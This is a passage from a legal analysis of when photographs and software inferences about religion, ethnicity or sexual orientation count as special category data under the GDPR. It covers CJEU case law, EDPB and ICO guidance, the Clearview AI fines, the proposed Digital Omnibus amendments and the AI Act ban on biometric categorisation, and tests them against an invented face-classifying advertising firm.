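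The CJEU accepted in paragraph 119 that a partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce sexual orientation from it. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics or religion, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction in paragraph 124, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". It added in paragraph 127 that excluding data which reveal sensitive information indirectly would undermine the protection. Publishing the names therefore counted as processing special category data.

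The ruling mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and trade union membership. The reasoning applies even more easily to religion and ethnic origin, because the article already uses the word "revealing" for them.

The commission in *OT* had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, and in 2023 the CJEU made explicit in *Meta Platforms* (Case C-252/21) that this does not matter. The case began when Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining data from other websites and apps with people's Facebook accounts. Some of those sites related to Article 9 characteristics, such as a gay dating site or the website of a political party. A visit doesn't prove that the visitor is gay or supports the party. In paragraphs 68 to 70, the court held that the prohibition applies if the data can reveal sensitive information about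 the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the controller wasn't trying to obtain it.

Under paragraph 89 of that judgment, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This affects anyone who copies pictures in bulk.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024, case C-21/23), the CJEU held that data can count as health data even when the deduction about a person's health is uncertain. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist had processed health data without the customers' explicit consent. The orders contained names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines. The court reasoned that an order links a medicine, and therefore the conditions it treats, to an identifiable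 person (paragraph 84). The customer might be buying the medicine for somebody else, but it is enough that it is for the customer "with a certain degree of probability, and not with absolute certainty" (paragraph 90).

The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, had taken the opposite view. Matheson's *CJEU Publishes a Flurry of GDPR-related Decisions* reports that he thought the link between such an order and the customer's health was too tenuous and hypothetical.

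### A false claim and a doping ban

Two later judgments show how far this reasoning extends. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an unidentified user of a Romanian online marketplace posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs of her. Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that nothing suggests the photographs were intimate. The sensitive information came from the claim beside them, which the CJEU treated as data about her sex life although it was untrue. A caption or label can therefore make an ordinary portrait part of a sensitive record.

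The CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026) is the first of these judgments to set a clear limit. Four Austrian athletes objected to the online publication of their names, sports, doping violations and bans. Such a notice is not health data if it does not mention the substance or method (paragraph 65). Even naming the substance is "generally insufficient" to make it health data (paragraph 66). It can become health data when combined with other information, such as that the athlete took the substance for a particular medical condition without applying for an exemption (paragraphs 67 and 68).

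In both the doping case and the pharmacy case, someone could link a named person to a substance, yet the outcomes differ. The judges did not explain why, but the difference makes sense because buying a medicine is stronger evidence of illness than taking a banned substance. People usually buy a medicine because somebody has the condition it treats, whereas athletes mostly take banned substances to perform better. If healthy athletes take a substance about as often as sick ones, its use is hardly evidence of illness.

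None of the judgments sets a minimum probability. In the kitchen example above, a small cross raised the probability that a woman was a practising Catholic to only 34%. A lawyer could cite *Lindenapotheke* to argue that the cross makes the photograph special category data, or the doping case to argue that it doesn't.

### A headscarf, a couple and a crowd outside a mosque

Suppose a company's website shows its employees with their names, and one of them wears a headscarf. Readers can deduce that she is probably Muslim, which takes fewer steps than deducing an illness from a medicine. After *Meta Platforms*, the company cannot defend itself by saying it has no interest in her religion. On a literal reading, publishing the picture is processing special category data.

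The EDPB's guidelines support the opposite conclusion. Footage of someone who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not special category data in itself, but Article 9 applies if a controller processes the footage to deduce a listed characteristic. By the same reasoning, the company would need an exception only if it used the picture to work out the employee's religion. The guidelines date from January 2020, before any of these judgments, and they don't bind the CJEU. Their emphasis on what the controller is trying to deduce is hard to reconcile with paragraph 69 of *Meta Platforms*.

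A wedding picture of two men, published with their names, is an easier case because it reveals at least as much as the partner's name in *OT*. The same reasoning applies to a wedding picture of a man and a woman, because heterosexuality is also a sexual orientation. An uncaptioned picture of two men with their arms around each other seems closer to the doping notice, because they may be brothers or teammates.

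Whether pictures of a crowd outside a mosque are special category data depends on how closely the camera shows people and how long it records. The EDPB says that a security camera does not fall under Article 9 just because its view includes a church, though its owner must weigh the interests of the people it films with special care. But it also says that pictures of identifiable people at a political event or on strike can reveal their opinions and fall under Article 9. Someone carrying a banner on a march usually supports the cause, while a passer-by outside a mosque may have no connection with it. The mosque pictures become more revealing if the camera records the same face every Friday, and if the owner runs face recognition on them, the rule on biometric data also applies.

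The table sets out how the three bodies would probably treat these pictures.

| Photograph and use | CJEU | EDPB guidelines | ICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named employee in a headscarf on a staff page | Arguably special category data | Ordinary data | Ordinary data |
| Wedding picture of two named men | Special category data | No direct example | Special category data |
| Security footage of people passing a mosque | Unclear | Ordinary data, but needs special care | Ordinary data |
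| Any of these, sorted by religion or sexual orientation | Special category data | Special category data | Special category data |

### The UK's test of intention

The ICO distinguishes information that clearly reveals a characteristic from information that only allows a guess. A statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y clearly reveals both men's sexual orientation, so it is special category data whatever the controller intends. Names and pictures that merely suggest a religion or an ethnicity are special category data only if the controller intends to infer that characteristic, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. If it intends either, its confidence in the inference makes no difference. A business that intends neither can therefore keep ordinary customer photographs without an Article 9 exception.

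An earlier version of the ICO's guidance covered inferences drawn with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but not an "educated guess", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Publishes New Guidance on Special Category Data*. A vendor could therefore have argued that its software was too inaccurate for the rule to apply. The ICO dropped certainty as a factor in April 2024, though it maintains that its underlying policy has not changed.

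The UK and EU tests differ most for a controller that holds revealing data and does nothing with them. A social network's record of a visit to a gay dating site falls under Article 9 in the EU, but in the UK it probably does so only once the network draws an inference from it or uses it to choose an advertisement. British courts may take the newer EU judgments into account, but CJEU decisions made after 2020 do not bind them, as Woods explains. The British position may change, since the ICO's *Special category data* carries a notice that it is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025.

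The UK test is easier to apply to an archive of old photographs, but it depends on the organisation's intention, which outsiders can't see. A company can collect a million portraits for an innocent purpose and start sorting them years later, and the people in them probably won't find out. The ICO partly addresses this by telling organisations to consider fairness where others might draw a sensitive inference from data they hold.

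### Does every photograph become sensitive?

Critics of the CJEU's approach object that almost any picture can reveal special category data. A face usually gives some impression of ethnic origin. If the controller's aim and the accuracy of the inference are both irrelevant, every portrait in a personnel file might be special category data. Better models make the problem worse, because what a picture is "capable of revealing" depends on who or what examines it. A photograph from which software could infer nothing sensitive in 2010 might therefore become special category data without being altered.

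The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch criticises the judges in *Lindenapotheke* for relying on the aim of a high level of protection, which it calls the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law. The criticism has some force, because that aim always supports the wider reading and sets no limit on how wide it can be.

*Russmedia* makes the objection matter in practice. According to *CJEU Case C-492/23*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), a marketplace operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse them unless the advertiser is the person concerned, can show that person's explicit consent or can rely on another exception. Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) argues that the ruling gives platforms an incentive to remove far more lawful expression. Woods points out that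 it is unclear how a platform could make these checks without scanning everything. For photographs, the absurd result is that a platform might have to run software that infers religion and sexual orientation to find the pictures that reveal them.

Defenders of the broad reading can cite Recital 51 to show that it does not cover every portrait. If every portrait revealed ethnic origin in the legal sense, the recital's statement that photographs are not systematically special category data would be meaningless. The argument is good but not decisive, since recitals don't bind as articles do and the only reason this one gives is the definition of biometric data. The doping judgment is stronger support because it shows that the judges will not accept every imaginable deduction, even though they have kept the broad formula.

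A broad reading also doesn't forbid every use. The CJEU noted in paragraph 92 of *Lindenapotheke* that a controller may process health data if it meets one of the conditions in Article 9(2). How much this helps ordinary users of photographs depends on how easily they can meet one of these conditions.

The best defence of disregarding the controller's aim is that otherwise the same published list of partners' names would be sensitive or not depending on what its publisher intended, although readers could misuse it equally well in either case. Paragraph 87 of *Lindenapotheke* gives this reason in general terms, referring to the risks of any processing of such data, whatever its stated purpose. The argument is convincing for data on the open internet, but much less so for photographs in a locked personnel file, where the risk depends on what the employer does with them next.

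### Purpose, harm and reasonable inferences

Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), propose a middle course that starts from the controller's purpose but could also treat data as sensitive when the circumstances make a sensitive inference likely, even if the controller does not seek one. A staff-page photograph of the employee in a headscarf would then normally be ordinary data, while a photograph from the waiting room of an HIV clinic would be sensitive whatever the controller intended. This is close to how the EDPB and the ICO already treat pictures and would need the least change in practice, but *Meta Platforms* leaves little room for starting from the controller's purpose.

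Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference has made the line between sensitive and ordinary data unworkable. He would abandon the categories and regulate uses of data according to the harm and risk they cause. That approach would suit photographs well. A list of accounts labelled "gay" is dangerous, but so is a picture that discloses where a victim of domestic violence now lives, even though Article 9 does not cover home addresses. However, a harm test would make protection less certain. Under Article 9, a man on the "gay" list need not show that anything bad is likely to happen to him. Under a harm test, companies would be the first to estimate the risk, and they have reason to estimate it low.

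In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt focus on what companies infer from data rather than on the data itself. They propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them, meaning inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

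A company that predicts sexual orientation from portraits would struggle to give any of the three explanations. Article 9 also lacks a reliability requirement. The CJEU applies the prohibition regardless of accuracy, so it covers bad classifiers but doesn't oblige anyone to test them. But a right against unreasonable inferences would do little about a revealing picture that a company publishes without inferring anything, so it would work better as an addition to Article 9 than as a replacement. And a very accurate classifier of ethnicity would meet the reliability requirement, so the outcome would depend on the vaguer judgement of what is acceptable.

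### The advertising firm under the test

For the invented advertising firm, these disagreements matter less than one might expect.

| What the firm does | Identifiable people? | Templates used to identify? | Listed characteristic revealed? | Special category data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts religion and sexual orientation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts by hair colour only | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably not |
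| Predicts both traits and adds names by face matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both grounds |

In the basic version of the example, the firm stores no names, but the account addresses make the people identifiable. The firm computes face templates without comparing them, so on the EDPB's approach the rule on biometric data does not apply. The firm is still processing special category data, because labelling an account "gay" or "Muslim" is processing data about sexual orientation or religion. The CJEU, the EDPB and the ICO would all reach that result, and it would be the same if the firm used a vision-language model and computed no templates.

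Accuracy is irrelevant under *Meta Platforms*, and in *Russmedia* the information was completely false. The firm's labels could therefore be special category data even though they are unreliable and only 17% of the people it flagged in the earlier calculation were gay.

The prohibition also protects people who are not on the "gay" list, because a prediction that someone is straight also concerns their sexual orientation. In that calculation, the firm therefore processes special category data about all 1,000,000 people, including the 770,000 it did not flag. Its training data are easier to classify because the people in them stated both traits themselves, so no inference is needed.

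The hair-dye variant is similar to the EDPB's shop example. Hair colour is not a listed characteristic, and it is only loosely connected with ancestry, so brown hair suggests little about where someone's family came from. The doping judgment supports treating such a weak clue as ordinary data. The firm should still check its output categories. If the software adds a label such as "hair covered", that group will contain many women in headscarves, and selling it as an audience would mean selling a rough list of Muslim women. The firm can also reduce the risk of later misuse by deleting the templates once it has recorded the hair colour. Anyone who reads the CJEU's formula literally could still argue that the portraits themselves reveal ethnic origin, and no judgment discussed here rules that out.

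When the firm matches faces with a gallery of named photographs, it computes templates to identify people uniquely, so the rule on biometric data applies even if the firm stops predicting religion and sexual orientation. As in the EDPB's hotel example, the rule covers everyone whose face the firm compares, including people who match nobody and the people in the gallery. The firm needs to assess separately any records it finds through a match. A parish newsletter that lists a man as a reader at Mass reveals his religion by deduction, much as a partner's name revealed sexual orientation in *OT*. If the face match was wrong, the firm has attached that man's religion to a stranger's account and holds special category data about both of them.

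## Finding out whether a GDPR exception permits the processing

A controller that handles special category data needs both a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). The CJEU confirmed this in *ZQ* (C-667/21, December 2023), where a German medical assessment service had written a report on the health of its own employee. Even if the exception for medical assessments applied, the service still needed an Article 6 basis.

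Article 6 lists six lawful bases for processing personal data. A company that copies strangers' photographs has no contract with them and usually no legal duty to use their data, so it usually has to rely on consent or legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, it must pursue a lawful aim, need the data for that aim, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own interests. Making money can be a lawful aim, but in paragraph 117 of *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that Facebook's users can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, so their interests prevail over the company's. People who have never dealt with a company have even less reason to expect such use of their data.

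Article 9(2) has no exception for legitimate interests, so a good business reason is never enough for special category data. Most of its exceptions apply only in particular settings, such as medical care or employment law. For example, a church may keep pictures of its members as long as it doesn't share them with outsiders without consent. For photographs from the internet, the exceptions worth checking are explicit consent, substantial public interest, research, and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

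### Consent from the person in the picture

Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and for special category data it also has to be explicit. A company that wants to predict someone's sexual orientation from their face would have to tell them so and get a clear statement of agreement before running the classifier. Accepting a social network's general terms doesn't count. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and their consent doesn't cover anyone else in the picture.

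Even companies with a direct relationship with users have found it hard to get valid consent for advertising. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for passing users' locations and device identifiers to advertisers. Grindr made users accept its whole privacy policy to use the app and did not ask them separately about this sharing. The authority treated the mere fact that someone used Grindr as data about their sexual orientation.

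In October 2026 the same authority fined one of the recipients, the advertising company Xandr, 92 million kroner, or €8.5 million (Kaldestad, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros*, 2026). *Vazamento de dados do Grindr rende multa recorde de R$ 48,4 milhões* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) reports that Xandr passed on users' internet addresses and device identifiers between July 2018 and April 2020, which exposed their sexual orientation in live auctions of advertising space. Microsoft, which bought Xandr in 2021, replied that the conduct came before the purchase. Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, 2026).

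The case involved no photograph, but it resembles that of the invented advertising firm because both companies deal with advertisers and not with the people whose orientation the data reveal. Enforcement was also slow. The complaint dates from 2020, according to *Privacy win* (2026) by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings cases against technology companies.

### Public interest and research

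The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, so a controller can't rely on it just by arguing that its project is good for society. That law must also be proportionate and include specific safeguards.

Whether shops may use face recognition to look for banned customers depends heavily on national law. In 2021 the Spanish authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for comparing every customer's face with those of people whom courts had barred from its stores. It found that no Spanish law gave the chain the public interest basis it needed. British law lists conditions under which the public interest exception applies, including the prevention and detection of unlawful acts. In 2023 the ICO closed an investigation into Facewatch, the company whose mismatch led a shop to expel the young woman described earlier. The ICO accepted that Facewatch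 had a legitimate purpose, and the company had changed its practices.

British law has another condition, for monitoring equality of opportunity, which can cover data on ethnicity and sexual orientation. An employer might rely on it to check whether its face recognition gate rejects some groups of staff more often than others. But the employer may not use the data for decisions about particular people, so it could not sort its staff by ethnicity.

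Research also needs a basis in EU or national law, and safeguards such as removing names and collecting no more data than the study requires. German law, for example, allows research on special category data without consent if the data are necessary for the research and the interest in doing it substantially outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A university repeating the dating-site experiment in Germany would have to show both. Qualifying for an exception would be easier for a study like the laboratory one on political views, because its participants can give explicit consent.

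A company can do research too, but calling a product research doesn't make it research. Selling an advertiser access to the people on a "gay" list adds nothing to general knowledge.

### A deliberate choice to tell everyone

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the prohibition for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Companies that copy public photographs are most likely to rely on this exception, but the CJEU reads it narrowly.

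In *Meta Platforms*, the court held that a person has manifestly made data public only if they intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public (paragraph 77). Visiting a gay dating site does not meet this test. Pressing a "like" button there does not meet it either, unless the person has knowingly chosen settings that show the result to an unlimited number of people. A post that only friends can see is therefore not manifestly public, even if the person has 2,000 friends.

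The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* suggest factors for a controller to consider, including whether the person changed a private setting to a public one, whether the network exists to connect friends or to reach strangers, and whether it made clear that anyone could see the post. They also suggest checking whether the person published the information or somebody else published or inferred it. A picture that is public only because of the network's default settings is weak evidence of a deliberate choice. Being able to view a picture without logging in doesn't show whether the person chose to make it public.

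*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024) concerned a statement by Maximilian Schrems, the campaigner who co-founded noyb, that he was gay. He had not put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but he received advertisements aimed at gay men. He made the statement in 2019 during a public panel discussion in Vienna, to criticise Facebook's use of data. The European Commission's office there streamed the discussion, and a recording appeared online.

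The CJEU accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public by saying this, and left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had. But the exception covers only what a person has disclosed, so the statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from other websites and apps, to choose advertisements for him. The court also held that the GDPR's principle of data minimisation forbids a social network from targeting advertisements with all the personal data it gathers, without any limit on time or type of data.

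### Whether a portrait makes an inference public

The CJEU has not yet ruled on whether someone who posts a portrait also makes public what software infers from it. After these two judgments, the answer is very probably no. The person chose to publish a likeness. A prediction that he is gay is new data, and he can't have intended to publish it if he didn't know anyone would make it. If a spoken statement of his orientation would not allow others to process other data about it, an ordinary portrait can hardly do so.

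The best counterargument starts from the CJEU's broad idea of sensitive data. If a portrait of a woman in a headscarf reveals her religion, then by publishing it she has published data that reveal her religion, and a company is only reading what she has shown. This argument works for a search engine that displays the picture or a newspaper that reprints it, because neither adds anything to what she chose to show. It works less well for a database of Muslims. She may have posted the picture because she liked it, but the company has added a label and a probability, and sells the result to buyers who want to find people like her.

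The argument that people deliberately disclosed the characteristic fails completely for a classifier that uses facial proportions or other patterns people can't see, because nobody can deliberately disclose something they don't know their face contains. If the prediction is wrong, the person didn't have the predicted characteristic to disclose.

By contrast, a man who writes "gay" on a profile he has knowingly opened to everyone has made that fact public, so a company may be able to record it without breaching Article 9. The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6, and it has to check his settings because the GDPR makes it, as controller, responsible for showing that it complies. A company that uses a program to copy a million profiles will rarely be able to tell which users chose to make theirs public.

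### Pictures uploaded by someone else

The exception applies only to data that the person concerned has made public. It doesn't cover a wedding picture of two men posted by a friend, or a photographer's pictures of a religious procession on a news site, because the people shown didn't publish them. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices add that people don't make sensitive data public just by walking into a camera's view.

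A photograph uploaded by someone else can probably count as made public by the person it shows if that person clearly intended the public to see it. Examples are a politician who invites the press to photograph his wedding to another man, and a woman who shares a friend's photograph of her baptism from her own public account. Agreeing to be photographed is weaker evidence of that intention. An employee who wears a headscarf may have agreed to appear on her company's staff page because refusing would have been awkward, and even if she agreed freely, she agreed to appear as an employee, not to publicise her religion.

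Bulk copying is hard to defend because a web page usually doesn't record whether the person in a picture put it there, asked for it or even knows about it. Face recognition could help by comparing the face with the account holder's other pictures, but computing templates to identify people itself needs an exception.

### Clearview AI and the European regulators

Clearview AI, an American company, has tested these rules on the largest scale. It copies photographs from websites and social networks, computes a template for each face, and sells searches to police forces. An officer uploads a picture and receives matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from.

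Six European authorities have ruled against it in the decisions below.

| Authority | Year | Penalty | Breach of Article 6 | Breach of Article 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million | Yes | Yes |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Yes | Yes |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Yes | Not among the breaches found |
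| Austria | 2023 | No fine | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Yes | Yes |

Clearview had nobody's consent, so the argument on Article 6 was about legitimate interests. The French authority accepted that people who post pictures can expect others to look at them, but they can't reasonably expect a company to feed those pictures into a face recognition system for the police. Most don't know that it has. The authority considered the intrusion too serious for a commercial interest to justify.

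Clearview is in a worse position under Article 9 than a company that only classifies faces. It computes templates so that its customers can find out who someone is, which is clearly unique identification. The public availability of the photographs did not exempt it, because a person who deliberately publishes a portrait has not published a face template, and many of the pictures came from other people.

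The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers there. The regulators found that Clearview does monitor people's behaviour, because a search can bring together pictures of one person from different places and years.

The British litigation over Clearview has mainly been about whether data protection law covers a company that serves foreign governments. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the ICO's fine against Clearview. It agreed that the company's service was related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the case fell outside data protection law because the customers were all foreign police and security bodies or their contractors. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that serving foreign governments doesn't exempt a private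 company from the law, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections to the penalty. The reversal matters beyond Clearview because otherwise any company could avoid the law by selling only to foreign states.

Clearview's EU fines, including the extra French penalty, total €95.7 million. By late 2025 there was no public record that the company had paid any of it. The Dutch authority noted that Clearview had not objected to its decision in time and so could no longer appeal. The authority also began to consider whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers because it thought administrative fines had failed.

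Efforts to have the data deleted have been little more successful. In 2021 the authority in Hamburg told Clearview to delete Matthias Marx's template, but not those of other people in Germany. Italy, Greece and France later ordered the company to delete the data of people in their territory. The French authority put the collection at 20 billion pictures in 2022, and the Dutch authority put it at more than 30 billion in 2024. Compliance would also be technically awkward, because a photograph doesn't show where its subject lives.

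The Clearview case is strong evidence of what the GDPR forbids, but it does little to show that the law can stop a company with no assets in Europe. Regulators can much more easily reach a controller in the EU, or such a company's European customers. In 2021, Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview.

### Duties that remain when an exception applies

An exception lifts only the prohibition in Article 9. A company that copies pictures from the internet must still tell the people in them, normally within a month, what data it holds, where it got the data and how it uses the data. Article 14 excuses controllers from this if it would take disproportionate effort, but regulators don't accept that excuse easily. In 2019 the Polish authority fined Bisnode for copying millions of people's details from public registers and notifying only those whose email addresses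 it had. Bisnode had objected to the cost of posting notices to the others. A court later set aside the amount of the fine but upheld the duty to notify people who were still in business.

A controller that plans to process special category data on a large scale must also assess the impact on people's rights before it starts. A serious assessment of a trait classifier would include the tests described earlier, most importantly measuring the share of flagged people who belong to the group. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the regulator before it goes ahead.

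People can ask for a copy of their data, including inferences about them. The CJEU held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data, so a label that software puts on a face must be too. A man who gets access may find that the company has wrongly labelled him gay. Correcting the label would mean telling the company his real orientation, so asking it to erase the label is usually better. He can also object at any time to the use of his data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

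Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding advertisements for flats from accounts labelled "Muslim" might have such an effect, unlike choosing an advertisement for shoes. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be the decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. A company that only supplies the labels can therefore come under Article 22.

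Automated decisions based on special category data are allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. It is not enough that the person has deliberately made the trait public. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the court added that the person may demand an explanation of how the software used their data, and that a list of weights in a formula is not sufficient. A seller who doesn't know whether a classifier relies on faces or shirt collars would struggle to give that explanation.

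### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. An earlier leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a trait. That would have undone much of *OT*, since a partner's name reveals sexual orientation only by deduction. It would also have helped companies argue that a photograph becomes sensitive only once someone labels it. The Commission dropped this limit from the published proposal, but added exceptions for sensitive data that remain in AI systems and for biometric verification.

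The exception for AI addresses the unintended collection of sensitive data. A developer who gathers billions of web pictures to train a general model will collect some of weddings and prayers, even without wanting to learn anyone's religion or orientation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommended adopting the exception. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that both exceptions would weaken protection of stated and inferred traits, especially in large and opaque systems. In comments to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, Latvia objected that a rule for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

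By April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU wanted to limit the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, explained that this would require developers to take effective steps to avoid sensitive data and to erase any they later find. If erasing the data would mean rebuilding the model, developers would instead have to keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The exception would not cover data that users enter in prompts or processing whose purpose requires sensitive data.

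The last two limits matter most for photographs. If a company uploads a portrait to a vision-language model and asks about the person's religion, either limit rules out the exception, because the company has entered the data through a prompt and its purpose is to learn a sensitive fact. The same text refers developers who need ethnicity labels for bias testing to other rules, including the EU AI Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), amendments to that act allow this use only as far as it is "strictly necessary".

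The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26) and kept the AI exception in this narrow form. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the exception covers sensitive data that end up in training sets incidentally, not data that a company collects on purpose, and carries the same duty to delete the incidental data or else keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

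The exception for verification would cover uses such as unlocking an account with one's face. The EU's data protection authorities supported it in a joint opinion in February 2026 but, Addleshaw Goddard reports, wanted the explanation to say that controllers should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. The May text kept the exception and followed that advice. It still excluded identification, so Clearview could not have used the exception. Anyone who plans to rely on this exception should check its final conditions in the October document, because the public debate has mostly been about AI training.

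That debate concerns Article 6. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would usually outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen is more cautious, since a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that objecting achieves little once a model has learned from the data. On either reading, Article 88bis would not lift the prohibition in Article 9.

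The Council would also keep the definition of personal data but add a rule on pseudonymised data much like the one in *EDPS v SRB*. Like that ruling, the new rule would rarely help someone who receives sharp portraits without names.

None of this is law yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. He expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate. The EU's heads of government had wanted a deal by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724* (2026).

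Parliament seems likely to ask for more protection than the Council. An early draft report would have strengthened privacy safeguards and removed some of the relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. In June, a joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in October the political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

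### The advertising firm's position

No GDPR exception permits the invented firm's predictions. The firm asked nobody for consent, no law gives it a public interest task, and selling audiences is not research. Even if the people in the pictures published their faces, they did not publish the firm's guesses about their religion and sexual orientation.

Its training data are a closer case. The people in them stated both traits on profiles that anyone could view, so Article 9 may allow the firm to use those statements if it can show that each person chose to make them public. That would not make it lawful to run the resulting classifier on other people. The firm would also need an Article 6 basis for the training, and the balance of interests looks unfavorable to the firm when the purpose is to expose traits that others have kept private.

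| What the firm does | Article 6 | Article 9 exception | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trains on traits people stated publicly | Doubtful | Possible, if they chose to make them public | Probably unlawful for this purpose |
| Predicts religion and sexual orientation | No | None | Unlawful |
| Sorts by hair colour only | Doubtful | Probably not needed | Probably unlawful without consent |
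| Adds names by face matching | No | None | Unlawful, for much the same reasons as Clearview |

The hair-dye variant avoids Article 9, but its operator still doesn't tell people what it is doing. If the operator notified them and let them object, it could argue that sorting by hair colour does little harm. But it computes face templates of people who have no connection with it, and in *Meta Platforms* the court put users' interests first even though the company ran the social network they used. Asking for consent would be safer, and some people might give it for hair colour.

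The Digital Omnibus would not permit the firm's main business. The firm is looking for religion and sexual orientation, so they are not incidental, and its face matching searches a gallery rather than verifying a claimed identity. Selling the labels would be difficult even if people consented to the predictions, because the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data.

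Unlike Clearview, the firm has its office and bank account in the EU. A regulator can order it to delete the pictures, templates and labels, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The people on its lists can also claim compensation for the harm they suffered.

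## Checking whether the EU AI Act bans the system

The GDPR regulates what a controller does with personal data, while the EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, much as product safety law regulates toys and machinery. Article 5 of the Act bans some of these systems. Article 5(1)(g), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans systems that infer certain sensitive traits from people's bodies or behaviour.

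*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) is the fullest official explanation of the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the article means. Because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission advises reading the bans narrowly, which helps companies in borderline cases.

### The five conditions

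The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its purpose is to deduce or infer their sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership.

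The ban covers providers, who develop a system and supply it or put it to use under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. According to the European Commission, it applies even if a company offers the system in the EU for free or builds it in-house for its own use. It also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

The Act does not apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a university could repeat the dating-site experiment without breaching the Act. Someone who privately runs a date's photograph through a classifier has no duties as a deployer, but the company that supplied the classifier still has duties as its provider.

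The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not allow or confirm a person's unique identification. If a classifier reduces a portrait to numbers too coarse to tell two people apart, those numbers can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Biometric data can also come from voices, gaits and typing rhythms.

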